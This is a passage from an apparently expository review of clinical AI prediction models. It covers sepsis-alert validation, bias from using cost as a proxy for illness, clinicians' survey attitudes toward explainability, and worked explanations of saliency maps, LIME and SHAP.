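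These figures also depend on how researchers score each hospital stay. They usually count only the highest score before sepsis or discharge, although staff receive alerts hour by hour. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three other hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one.

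Unlike those hospitals, Mass General Brigham had trained version 2 on its own patients, and its AUROC for predictions over eight hours was 0.84. The two studies calculated this figure differently, so the gap is only weak evidence that local training helps. The per-stay scores, 0.86 and 0.89, barely differ.

### Readability, secrecy and local testing

Version 2 ranks patients better than version 1, which is the more readable type of model. But version 2 was also trained locally and with a new definition of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues judged both versions by that new definition. The result therefore doesn't show that hospitals have to give up readability to get accuracy. Nobody has published a comparison with a readable model trained locally with the same definition. Caruana's additive models nearly matched or beat opaque ones on similar tables of patient findings, so the difference in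 accuracy might be small.

Secrecy explains little of the model's 0.63 result, because publishing the formula would not have changed its scores. Epic told Jercich that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but its technical documents sit behind a customer login, so outside researchers and patients could not inspect the formula. Secrecy more plausibly explains the delay in independent testing. Hospitals used version 1 for about three years before the Michigan team published its test, and during that time anyone without access had to rely on Epic's figures.

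A customer could have found one of the model's faults by reading the formula. If antibiotics raise the score, some alerts will arrive after the doctor has started treatment. But finding the AUROC of 0.63, or the proportion of late alerts, required running the model on patients.

The low score was mostly due to the model's design: the billing codes, the timing of onset, the use of antibiotics as an input and data from only three health systems. So many hospitals relied on the weak model because they had not tested it locally. A hospital that had run version 1 silently for a few months could have discovered the problem before its nurses received any alerts. Local training, unlike testing, changes the model itself, but version 1 had fixed weights and did not offer it.

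### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began building its own sepsis alert system in 2016, after an earlier one had exhausted staff without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the result, a neural network called Sepsis Watch that went live in the emergency department in November 2018. A statistical method fills the gaps between a patient's irregular measurements, and the network then updates the patient's risk of sepsis every hour.

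Duke's clinical leaders knowingly gave up interpretability for a better positive predictive value. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but largely the same treatment for all of them, so a doctor would gain little from knowing why the score was high. That argument would be much weaker for a model used to choose between treatments.

The team put most of its effort into what happens after an alert. Specialist nurses, rather than the busy emergency staff, watch a list of patients on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk. A patient moves to the treatment list only after the attending physician has reviewed the case and agreed. The first design let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the team removed this option so that every patient stayed visible. Tuttle and colleagues later found a risk in hiding alerts when they simulated muting Epic's version 2 for eight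 hours after each one. Its AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful alerts.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters from four emergency sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a good result for a black box in hospitals unlike the one where it was built. The AUROC varied much less than that of version 1 of Epic's model did across nine hospitals.

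The Summa test does not establish that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's version 2, because the Summa patients were all emergency patients, among whom both models have an easier task. Valan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of between 0.177 and 0.252 for Sepsis Watch, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.24 for version 2. This measure is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls until the model catches every case. It depends on how common sepsis is, so the comparison is loose, but both systems would produce many false alarms. The Summa test also used records from 2020 and 2021, so it could not show how staff there would respond to the alerts.

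### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's model for diabetic eye disease, which the Royal Society praised in 2017, had a different kind of problem in practice. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations of a later version at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take weeks. The model was meant to give an answer in minutes, and its sensitivity and specificity had both been above 90% in earlier tests.

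The developers had designed the system to reject any photograph too poor to grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Most clinics had no room they could darken properly, and poor lighting spoiled many of the pictures. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason.

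The clinics also had to upload every image, and slow connections held up the queue. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened only about half the patients they had planned to.

Rejecting a bad photograph is sensible, because a wrong guess could leave someone with eye disease believing they are healthy. But sensitivity measured on good photographs does not describe the whole service. If the model finds 90% of the disease in the 79% of images it accepts, and disease is equally common in the rest, it finds about 71% of all cases. Cases in the rejected images are found only if the patient sees the specialist.

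None of these problems came from the model being a black box. The clinics would have had the same trouble with an interpretable model that needed equally sharp images, and even a perfect explanation of each grade would not have fixed the lighting or the slow connection. Google's team later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected images before asking any patient to travel.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

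American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) audited one widely used product at a large teaching hospital by comparing its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

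The software did not use race as an input, yet at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the programme had selected equally sick patients from both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified, rather than 17.7%.

The cause was the developer's choice to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for future illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it would have passed an ordinary validation, which compares predictions with the outcome the model was trained on.

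The auditors found the bias because they could compare the scores with blood pressure, blood sugar and other direct measures of health. They did not need to follow the software's calculations. An explanation that listed a patient's past spending as the main reason for a low score would have been truthful, and might have led someone to ask why spending mattered so much, but it would not have shown that equally sick patients were getting different scores. The disclosure that the software predicted spending in dollars was more useful.

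The researchers worked with the developer to keep the same type of model but have it predict a mixture of health and cost instead. Changing only the target in this way reduced the bias by 84%.

### How many hospitals check their models

The Michigan study and the Obermeyer audit came from researchers at unusually well-resourced institutions. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey to describe what ordinary hospitals do. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their health records system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

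Federal figures for 2024 are higher. The US health department's technology office reports in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) that about four in five hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy, a similar share had monitored it after introducing it, and about three in four had checked it for bias. Part of the apparent rise may come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that test only some of their models.

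Both sets of figures are self-reported, so a hospital that once looked at a vendor's dashboard could give the same answer as one that ran a model silently for six months. The Epic record also suggests that checking does not always lead to action. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

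### When doctors act on the alerts

Studies of systems in clinical use can show what old records cannot, such as dim rooms, failed connections and the number of alerts that reach a nurse. They are much less reliable for measuring accuracy, because an alert can change the patient's outcome, which researchers then use to judge whether the alert was right.

Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Doctors treat all 20 early and prevent 5 cases. Only 15 patients then meet the definition of sepsis, so the positive predictive value appears to be 15% rather than 20%, and the 5 patients who benefited most from the alerts count as false alarms.

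The error can also make the alerts look more accurate than they are. Suppose they lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 more patients, whose organs are failing because of heart disease. Under Sepsis-3, those orders count as suspected infection, so all 10 patients meet the definition of sepsis. The positive predictive value appears to be 25%, although the true figure without any intervention would have been 20%. If everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis and no one orders a culture or antibiotics, that patient does not count as a case.

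Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their results for version 2, but they point out that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch and that staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. During the comparison, however, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so any sepsis cases recorded because of an alert would have favoured version 2. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, but a silent test can't show whether the alerts help anyone.

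Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces alerts can make the alerts look more effective than they are. In the study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die one year, and the next year has the same numbers plus 50 mild cases with one death, mortality falls from 20% to 14% even if the alerts save no one.

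*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) shows how little before-and-after comparisons can establish. The model was less accurate at two children's emergency departments than its vendor had reported. Yet after it was introduced, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner, perhaps because each alert prompted staff to gather and discuss the patient. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this difference could be due to chance. The recorded rate of sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34% of visits, as one would expect if staff had started to recognise milder cases. A randomised trial could separate the effect of the alerts from these other changes.

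## What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

Doctors generally say they prefer a model that gives reasons. Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians, and 88% preferred output with an explanation. The survey described an invented patient who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. According to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a hypothetical machine learning calculator estimated the patient's risk and recommended what to do, such as sending the patient home. The physicians then said how they would act, which the researchers treated as a measure of trust. The method of explanation made no difference to those answers.

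Diprose and colleagues also did not ask whether physicians would accept a less accurate calculator in return for an explanation, so the 88% shows how many like an explanation when they give up nothing to get it. A hospital choosing between two products needs to know how much accuracy its doctors would give up for an explanation.

### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explainability. In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing and questioning experts before they answer a policy question. In February 2019, 18 jurors in Manchester and 18 in Coventry met for five days and voted on which of three systems the National Health Service (NHS) or another body should use in four situations.

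| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Below human experts | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest | Equal to human experts | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Deep learning | Above human experts | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical situations, 86% and 92% of the jurors chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanations. Only 22% of the same jurors chose it for criminal justice, so they did value explanations in some situations. They thought a wrong medical answer could kill someone or waste a kidney. One group compared a transplant to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors who favoured explanations said that reasons help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. Reasons are much more useful to a rejected job applicant, who can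 use them in the next application, than to a stroke patient. The Royal Society's public dialogue groups had made a similar distinction between diagnoses and loans.

Thirteen of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for a transplant patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one.

The jurors' votes show what people want when a system's accuracy is certain and explanation does reduce it. The organisers had set the three accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice, not to match real products, so the jurors could assume that the deep learning system would outperform experts on the patients it was going to treat. Hospitals often can't assume this, as the record of Epic's sepsis model shows. The juries also assumed that explanation reduces accuracy, although Caruana's readable models lost little or no accuracy on tables of patient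 findings.

Clinicians gave similar answers in interviews about electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines now routinely print a suggested reading. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 NHS clinicians from emergency medicine, cardiology, anaesthesia, critical care and general practice. Most did not particularly want to understand how a future algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. An emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed". Others described their own reading of ECGs as a black box that relied partly on instinct.

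The researchers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm themselves, so this answer was not the most convenient one for their project. But they had defined explainability as the ability to understand every step from input to output, a very demanding standard. The same clinicians could do without a full account of the calculation, but they liked a display that coloured the part of the trace the algorithm had used, which they could check against the recording.

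Duke's clinical leaders made the same choice for a real product, Sepsis Watch, giving up interpretability for a better positive predictive value. They could do so after seeing its results on their own patients, but the jurors and the ECG clinicians had no such results.

### Where explanation ranks among other wishes

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed American physicians about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026. It asked them to rate 21 factors that might help them adopt an AI tool. The AMA (2025) published the ratings for all 21 factors from the second survey, which 1,183 physicians answered in November 2024. The table shows some of them.

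| Factor | Physicians who rated it important |
|---|---|
| A channel for feedback when problems arise | 88% |
| Assurance of data privacy | 85% |
| Cover under the physician's malpractice insurance | 83% |
| Safety and efficacy validated by a trusted body and monitored over time | 82% |
| No liability for the model's errors | 82% |
| Proof that it is as good as traditional care or better | 81% |
| Confidence that bias has been addressed | 67% |
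| Understanding the model's inputs and outputs (a "white box" or explainable model) | 58% |
| Use by other physicians they know | 46% |

A majority of physicians considered explainability important, but it ranked 18th of the 21 items. Many more wanted validation, insurance and somewhere to report problems. The year before, 62% had considered explainability important.

The wording of the explanation item may have lowered its score. It combines knowing a model's inputs and outputs with being able to follow what happens between them, and a doctor can do the first without the second. In the same survey, 77% of physicians said that clear information and references explaining how the AI made its decisions would be useful, slightly more than the 73% who said the same of performance metrics and validation. Physicians ranked explanation near the bottom among things that would help them adopt a tool,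 but fairly high among things that would help them understand its capabilities.

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. This time 88% rated validated safety and efficacy as important, and 86% data privacy. The AMA again tested 21 factors but published percentages for only a few, not including explainability. All but two factors were rated important by a majority, the exceptions evidently being recommendations from leaders (48%) and use by colleagues (44%). If explainability was still on the list, more than half of the physicians must have rated it important.

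The AMA also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust and adoption. Clear liability rules came first, with 31% of physicians putting them at the top. Monitoring of products after release came second and more oversight of AI devices came third. No option concerned explanations, so the ranking can't show whether physicians want them more than liability rules. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the options changed. In 2024 there were five, none of them about liability, and oversight of devices came first.

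The 2024 ratings allow a rough comparison because they covered both subjects. Protection from liability scored 82% and explainability 58%. The two wishes may be connected, since a doctor who is liable for a model's mistake has a reason to ask what the model relied on. If the law moved more of the liability to manufacturers, doctors' demand for explanations might fall.

### When clinicians want a reason

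Averages do not show when an explanation would be most useful. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warned of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and gave the three main factors behind each warning. Two post-hoc explanation methods had produced different lists of factors for the same patient. In one case, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out.

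The disagreement did not greatly worry the participants, because they would have examined the patient either way. Six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation that she "would probably always take that seriously". But every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the interviews cannot show how these clinicians would have reacted to a convincing explanation of a false alarm.

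Interviewees thought reasons mattered more for difficult decisions than for routine ones. A nurse contrasted assigning a patient to a bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Some also thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations help establish trust at first and become less important as users gain experience of a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, and none had used an AI-driven alert system at work.

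People also want reasons when a model disagrees with a doctor. Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 German physicians in December 2023 for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. One of them said he would be sceptical of an AI that simply gave a different diagnosis from his own, but would trust it if he could fully understand it. Cancer specialists and other experts in *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* also thought a physician would be hard to convince of a black-box prediction that went against clinical intuition. Two of those experts disagreed, calling explainability overrated and impossible to achieve without losing performance.

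A German radiologist considered the debate over explanation futile. "I don't understand how an MRI works," he said, but he trusted the image anyway. He would also accept an AI he didn't understand, as long as it was always correct. Unlike the physics of an MRI scanner, however, a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next.

Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. That habit would help them catch an error like the asthma rule, but not a shortcut whose explanation sounds medically sensible.

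### How many clinicians are reluctant

Surveys find less resistance to AI than the slow uptake of diagnostic models might suggest. *Acceptance of clinical artificial intelligence among physicians and medical students*, a 2022 systematic review, found that in 38 of the 45 studies that asked about attitudes, more than 60% of respondents were optimistic. For *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025) surveyed 941 physicians at American teaching hospitals during 2023. Of the 795 who could not use AI at work or did not know whether they were allowed to, 82% said they would use it if they could.

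The other 144 are the clearest sample of reluctant doctors in these surveys. They could tick several reasons, and 58.3% chose a poor understanding of AI while 56.3% chose distrust of its accuracy. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues take the first figure as a reason for developers to supply explanations. It could equally be a reason for hospitals to run courses, because not knowing what machine learning is differs from not seeing why a model flagged a particular patient. Of all 941 physicians, 81.1% said proof of AI's success in clinical practice would encourage them to use it, and 72.6% said better integration into their work would.

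Heinrichs and colleagues found more concern about opacity in Germany. They surveyed 498 physicians between February 2021 and January 2022, and 75.7% named a lack of transparency in AI decisions as a drawback. Liability for errors was a more common concern, at 82.5%. The physicians were still mostly favourable towards AI, and 89.8% considered it an aid for medical staff.

The AMA's headline figure for 2026, 81%, overstates how many physicians use AI. It is the share who reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice. Only 72% said they used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes, and the other 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The AMA nevertheless says in its summary that over 80% of respondents use AI, and The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* repeated the 81% as physicians who "are using AI in their practices".

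Most of that use has little to do with the models described in earlier sections. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A doctor who is happy for software to draft a letter may still not want it to read a scan, so the growth in overall use doesn't show that doctors are no longer reluctant to use diagnostic models.

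### Specialty, experience and country

Specialists in image-heavy fields are often enthusiastic. The 2022 review cites a survey of 487 pathologists from 59 countries in which 75% were enthusiastic about progress in AI, and another of 1,271 dermatologists from 92 countries in which 77% agreed that AI would improve their practice. Heinrichs and colleagues found no difference in attitudes between specialties, but they surveyed 303 radiologists and only 33 surgeons, so they could easily have missed a difference. In the American teaching hospitals, surgeons were unsurprisingly more interested than other physicians in AI for surgical decisions (28.8% compared with 7.6%).

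Experience has no consistent effect on doctors' attitudes to AI. At the American hospitals, doctors in specialist training were more willing to use AI than fully trained ones (84.6% against 77.7%). In Germany, chief physicians were less sceptical than trainees, but neither age nor years in practice made a difference. *Physicians’ attitudes and perceptions toward the integration of artificial intelligence* reports that among children's cancer and blood specialists in Saudi Arabia, fellows and associate consultants were more positive than the more junior residents and registrars, but doctors with 11 to 15 years of experience were less positive than younger colleagues.

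Familiarity with AI was one of the strongest predictors of enthusiasm in the German survey. This may mean that experience reassures doctors, but enthusiasts are also more likely to seek out AI, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers in Asia and the Middle East often use UTAUT, a standard theory of technology adoption. It predicts use from whether people expect a tool to be helpful and easy to use, whether people around them favour it and whether their organisation supports it. Shi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians*, applied an extended version to 4,024 physicians across China in early 2024, a much larger sample than the AMA's.

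A smaller study based on the same theory shows how such surveys can miss the main obstacle. *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined why doctors use AI less in western China than in the richer east. It tested seven likely explanations at a large hospital in the capital of the country's poorest province. Only social influence predicted whether doctors were willing to adopt the technology. Follow-up interviews found that many staff barely knew the technology existed. The researchers blamed administrators, who had neither bought the tools nor trained anyone to use them.

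*Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* reports that 71.6% of its respondents, healthcare workers in Saudi Arabia, were willing to use AI, but only 37% thought that their organisations gave them enough resources and support. They worried mainly about diagnostic errors and legal responsibility, not about losing their jobs. American and German doctors have similar concerns. The studies' questions and samples differ too much to rank countries by how willing their doctors are to use AI.

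At the American teaching hospitals, rural physicians were less willing to use AI than urban ones (72.3% against 83.3%). The survey does not show why, but rural doctors would have good reason to ask whether a model built on data from a big city hospital suits their patients.

### Whether failures in new hospitals cause the reluctance

Clinicians should mention models' failures elsewhere if these were the main reason for their reluctance, and a few do. One Australian intensive care doctor told Rahman and colleagues that he would trust a system sooner if someone demonstrated that it outperformed clinicians "in the type of hospital I am in", with similar electronic systems. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), Goerss, Byskov and colleagues interviewed 55 clinicians, managers, developers and others in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Interviewees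 warned that a product the vendor had tested extensively could perform differently in a local hospital, and that AI might work better for some populations than others.

In the AMA's 2024 survey, 76% of physicians said that evidence that a tool had proved useful and effective "among similar practices" would help them understand its capabilities, almost the same share as wanted information on how it made decisions (77%). Many doctors therefore care whether a tool works in practices like theirs, but their answers do not show that past failures are the reason.

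Clinicians also cannot be put off by a failure they have not heard about. A radiologist in the European study assumed that someone responsible had checked "every icon that lands on my desktop", and did not think it was a radiologist's job to question a certified product. Goerss and colleagues call this a dangerous gap in responsibility, because they believe current certification rules fit AI poorly and leave much of the quality control to users. Many American hospitals had not tested their models on local patients, so doctors who make the same assumption may be too willing to use them.

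Errors that doctors can see for themselves affect their trust. The NHS clinicians called current ECG software "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned in training to ignore it. A junior doctor remembered a machine that printed "STEMI", a serious type of heart attack, above a trace on which she could find no sign of one. She was terrified because she could not tell whether she or the machine was wrong. An explanation that pointed to part of the trace might have helped her decide.

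These clinicians distrusted the machines because of their mistakes, though most were still hopeful about future AI. They could recognise the mistakes because they could read an ECG themselves. When a sepsis model moves to a new hospital and starts raising more false alarms, nurses notice, and the Australian participants said that too many false alarms would destroy their trust. Missed cases are much harder to notice because they produce no alert, so they are less likely to damage trust.

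None of these researchers measured clinicians' trust in a model before and after it made an error. The evidence that visible errors affect trust is suggestive but weak, because it comes from what clinicians remember and expect.

### Other reasons to hold back

Liability has better support as a cause. It led the German list of drawbacks and the AMA's list of regulatory wishes, and it was among the main worries in Saudi Arabia. Part of the problem is uncertainty over who would be blamed. When Heinrichs and colleagues asked who should answer for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, 62.7% of physicians named the physician and 57.2% named the manufacturer; many chose both. This concern would remain even if models performed equally well in every hospital, because they would still make some errors.

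Workload and money deter hospitals as well as individuals. European interviewees described purchases that took many months, sometimes more than a year, and involved lawyers, data protection officers, IT staff and suppliers. A radiologist said that trying a promising application sometimes wasn't worth the effort, because the price would rule it out. Some clinicians also doubted that AI would save them time. One German radiologist expected a department that now reads 50 CT scans to simply have to read 60.

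Many doctors have no suitable AI tool available to them. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, 22 of 44 Austrian physicians said that AI was not available at their workplace, and 17 mentioned high costs. These barriers reflect employers' budgets and are not evidence that the doctors are reluctant to use AI.

Loss of skill differs from the other concerns because a better model could make it worse. If a model is usually right, doctors have less reason to practise reading the scan or trace themselves, and they may be less able to catch the occasional error. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 70% of physicians were clearly worried that medical students and trainees would lose skills, while 28% worried about their own. The AMA's figure of 88% also includes people who were only mildly concerned. Physicians with less than 10 years in practice were more likely to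 worry about their own skills than those with over 30 years (35% against 21%).

The ECG clinicians thought that a display showing what the algorithm had based its diagnosis on could teach junior doctors to read the trace, whereas a diagnosis alone could make them "lazy". Teaching is a reason to want explanations that is separate from checking whether the model is right.

### Who answers, and what they do afterwards

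People who answer surveys about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The German Radiological Society helped distribute the German survey, which is why 61% of the respondents were radiologists. Heinrichs and colleagues' 76% completion rate counts only people who had already agreed to take part. The 498 completed surveys are a third of the 1,492 visits to the link. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues relied on training programme coordinators to pass on their survey. Only 645 of the 4,405 programmes confirmed doing so, and nobody knows how many physicians received it.

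Interview samples are smaller and often come from the researchers' own contacts. Rahman and colleagues began with current and former collaborators, who then suggested others. In *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure*, emergency physicians viewed machine learning favourably despite a limited understanding of how it worked, but some were more comfortable with the change because they knew the researchers personally. Interviews like these can uncover reasons that a questionnaire leaves out, but can't show how common those reasons are.

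The wording of survey questions can also influence the answers. When a list of drawbacks includes "lack of transparency", people may tick it who would never have raised it themselves. Rating scales let physicians call nearly everything important, as they did with 19 of the AMA's 21 factors. In *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure*, only 8% of emergency physicians disagreed that they would be comfortable using a model to help with decisions after being educated on how it worked. That condition makes it easier to agree, and the answers don't show how many physicians would be comfortable without the education.

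Doctors may say they require explanations from AI and still use tools built on language models, which are black boxes. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports that about two-thirds of a small sample of American hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on the wards, used AI at work. They used it mainly to answer medical questions, list possible diagnoses and decide on treatment, often with freely available tools that their hospitals had not integrated into their systems. In the AMA's surveys, the share of physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026.

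Even these figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether a doctor follows the AI's suggestion, checks it or ignores it. An intensive care nurse may honestly tell an interviewer that she would take every alert seriously, then react differently to the tenth false alarm of a night shift.

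## Whether explanation methods show what the model did

The intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed saw two explanation methods list different factors for the same patient. Such methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A doctor needs to know what a method measures and whether its result is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a faithful explanation for an image identifies every region that substantially influences the model's output and no others.

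### Saliency maps

Software can calculate how much a neural network's score would change, per unit of brightness, if one pixel became slightly brighter. This slope, written ∂S/∂x for a score S and a pixel x, is the simplest measure of a pixel's importance. A basic saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its slope.

Slopes describe only the effect of tiny changes. When a network already gives a tumour a probability near 100%, making a pixel slightly brighter barely changes that probability, so even the pixels that show the tumour can have slopes near zero. A variant called integrated gradients starts with a blank image, turns it into the real one in small steps and adds up the slopes along the way. Another variant, guided backpropagation, works back through the network's layers and discards negative slopes.

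*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses regions instead of single pixels. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied it to a network whose last image layer divides an X-ray into a 10 × 10 grid. The layer has 1,024 channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each square. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average slope of the diagnosis score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. Software then stretches the grid over the X-ray. The map shows roughly where the evidence for a diagnosis lay, but its 32 × 32-pixel squares are too coarse to outline a small nodule.

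### LIME's local stand-in

LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to imitate a black box in the neighbourhood of one patient. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the black box on every copy. Then it fits a simple weighted sum of the patches to the black box's scores by making this total as small as possible:

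sum over all copies of: closeness to the original × (black-box score − stand-in's score)²

The patches with the largest weights in the stand-in form the explanation. For a health record, the software varies findings instead of patches. In an example by Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and a headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

The stand-in only approximates the black box, as the Royal Society warned of such second systems. If the black box's score changes in a complicated way for cases similar to the one being explained, no weighted sum will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how poor the fit is and show this to the user.

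### SHAP, with a worked example

SHAP takes the difference between a patient's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a black-box model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicts 10% on average, but 21% for a 70-year-old who is breathing fast and has asthma. SHAP must account for the extra 11 percentage points. It starts by calculating the model's average prediction with some facts about this patient fixed and the rest varying as they do among other patients.

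| Facts fixed | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 17% |
| Fast breathing | 18% |
| Asthma | 7% |
| Age and fast breathing | 30% |
| Age and asthma | 11% |
| Fast breathing and asthma | 12% |
| All three | 21% |

Asthma's effect depends on which other facts are already fixed. It lowers the prediction by 3 points if no others are fixed, by 6 if either age or breathing is, and by 9 if both are. Shapley's rule fixes the facts in every possible order and averages the changes each fact makes.

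| Order | Age | Fast breathing | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, breathing, asthma | +7 | +13 | −9 |
| Age, asthma, breathing | +7 | +10 | −6 |
| Breathing, age, asthma | +12 | +8 | −9 |
| Breathing, asthma, age | +9 | +8 | −6 |
| Asthma, age, breathing | +4 | +10 | −3 |
| Asthma, breathing, age | +9 | +5 | −3 |
| Average | +8 | +9 | −6 |

The explanation is therefore 10 + 8 + 9 − 6 = 21. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

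φᵢ = sum over all S of: [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the average prediction with the inputs in S fixed. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 when S contains none or both of the others and 1/6 when S contains one. Asthma's share is (−3)/3 + (−6)/6 + (−6)/6 + (−9)/3, which equals −6.

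Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Their proof takes the averages in the first table as given, but in practice those averages are the weak point, because software usually fills in the varying facts as if the inputs were independent. For a model that uses body weight and body mass index, it might combine a weight of 50 kg with an index of 40, which describes almost no adult. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores combinations that almost never occur. The 46 findings in the pneumonia data would also give about 70 trillion sets of facts, so software estimates the shares from a sample.

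### Why a high attribution is not a cause

The −6 for asthma correctly describes the invented model, but a doctor could wrongly take it to mean that asthma protects people with pneumonia. The Pittsburgh team found the same error in its rules, and the asthma term in Caruana's additive model could be misread in the same way.

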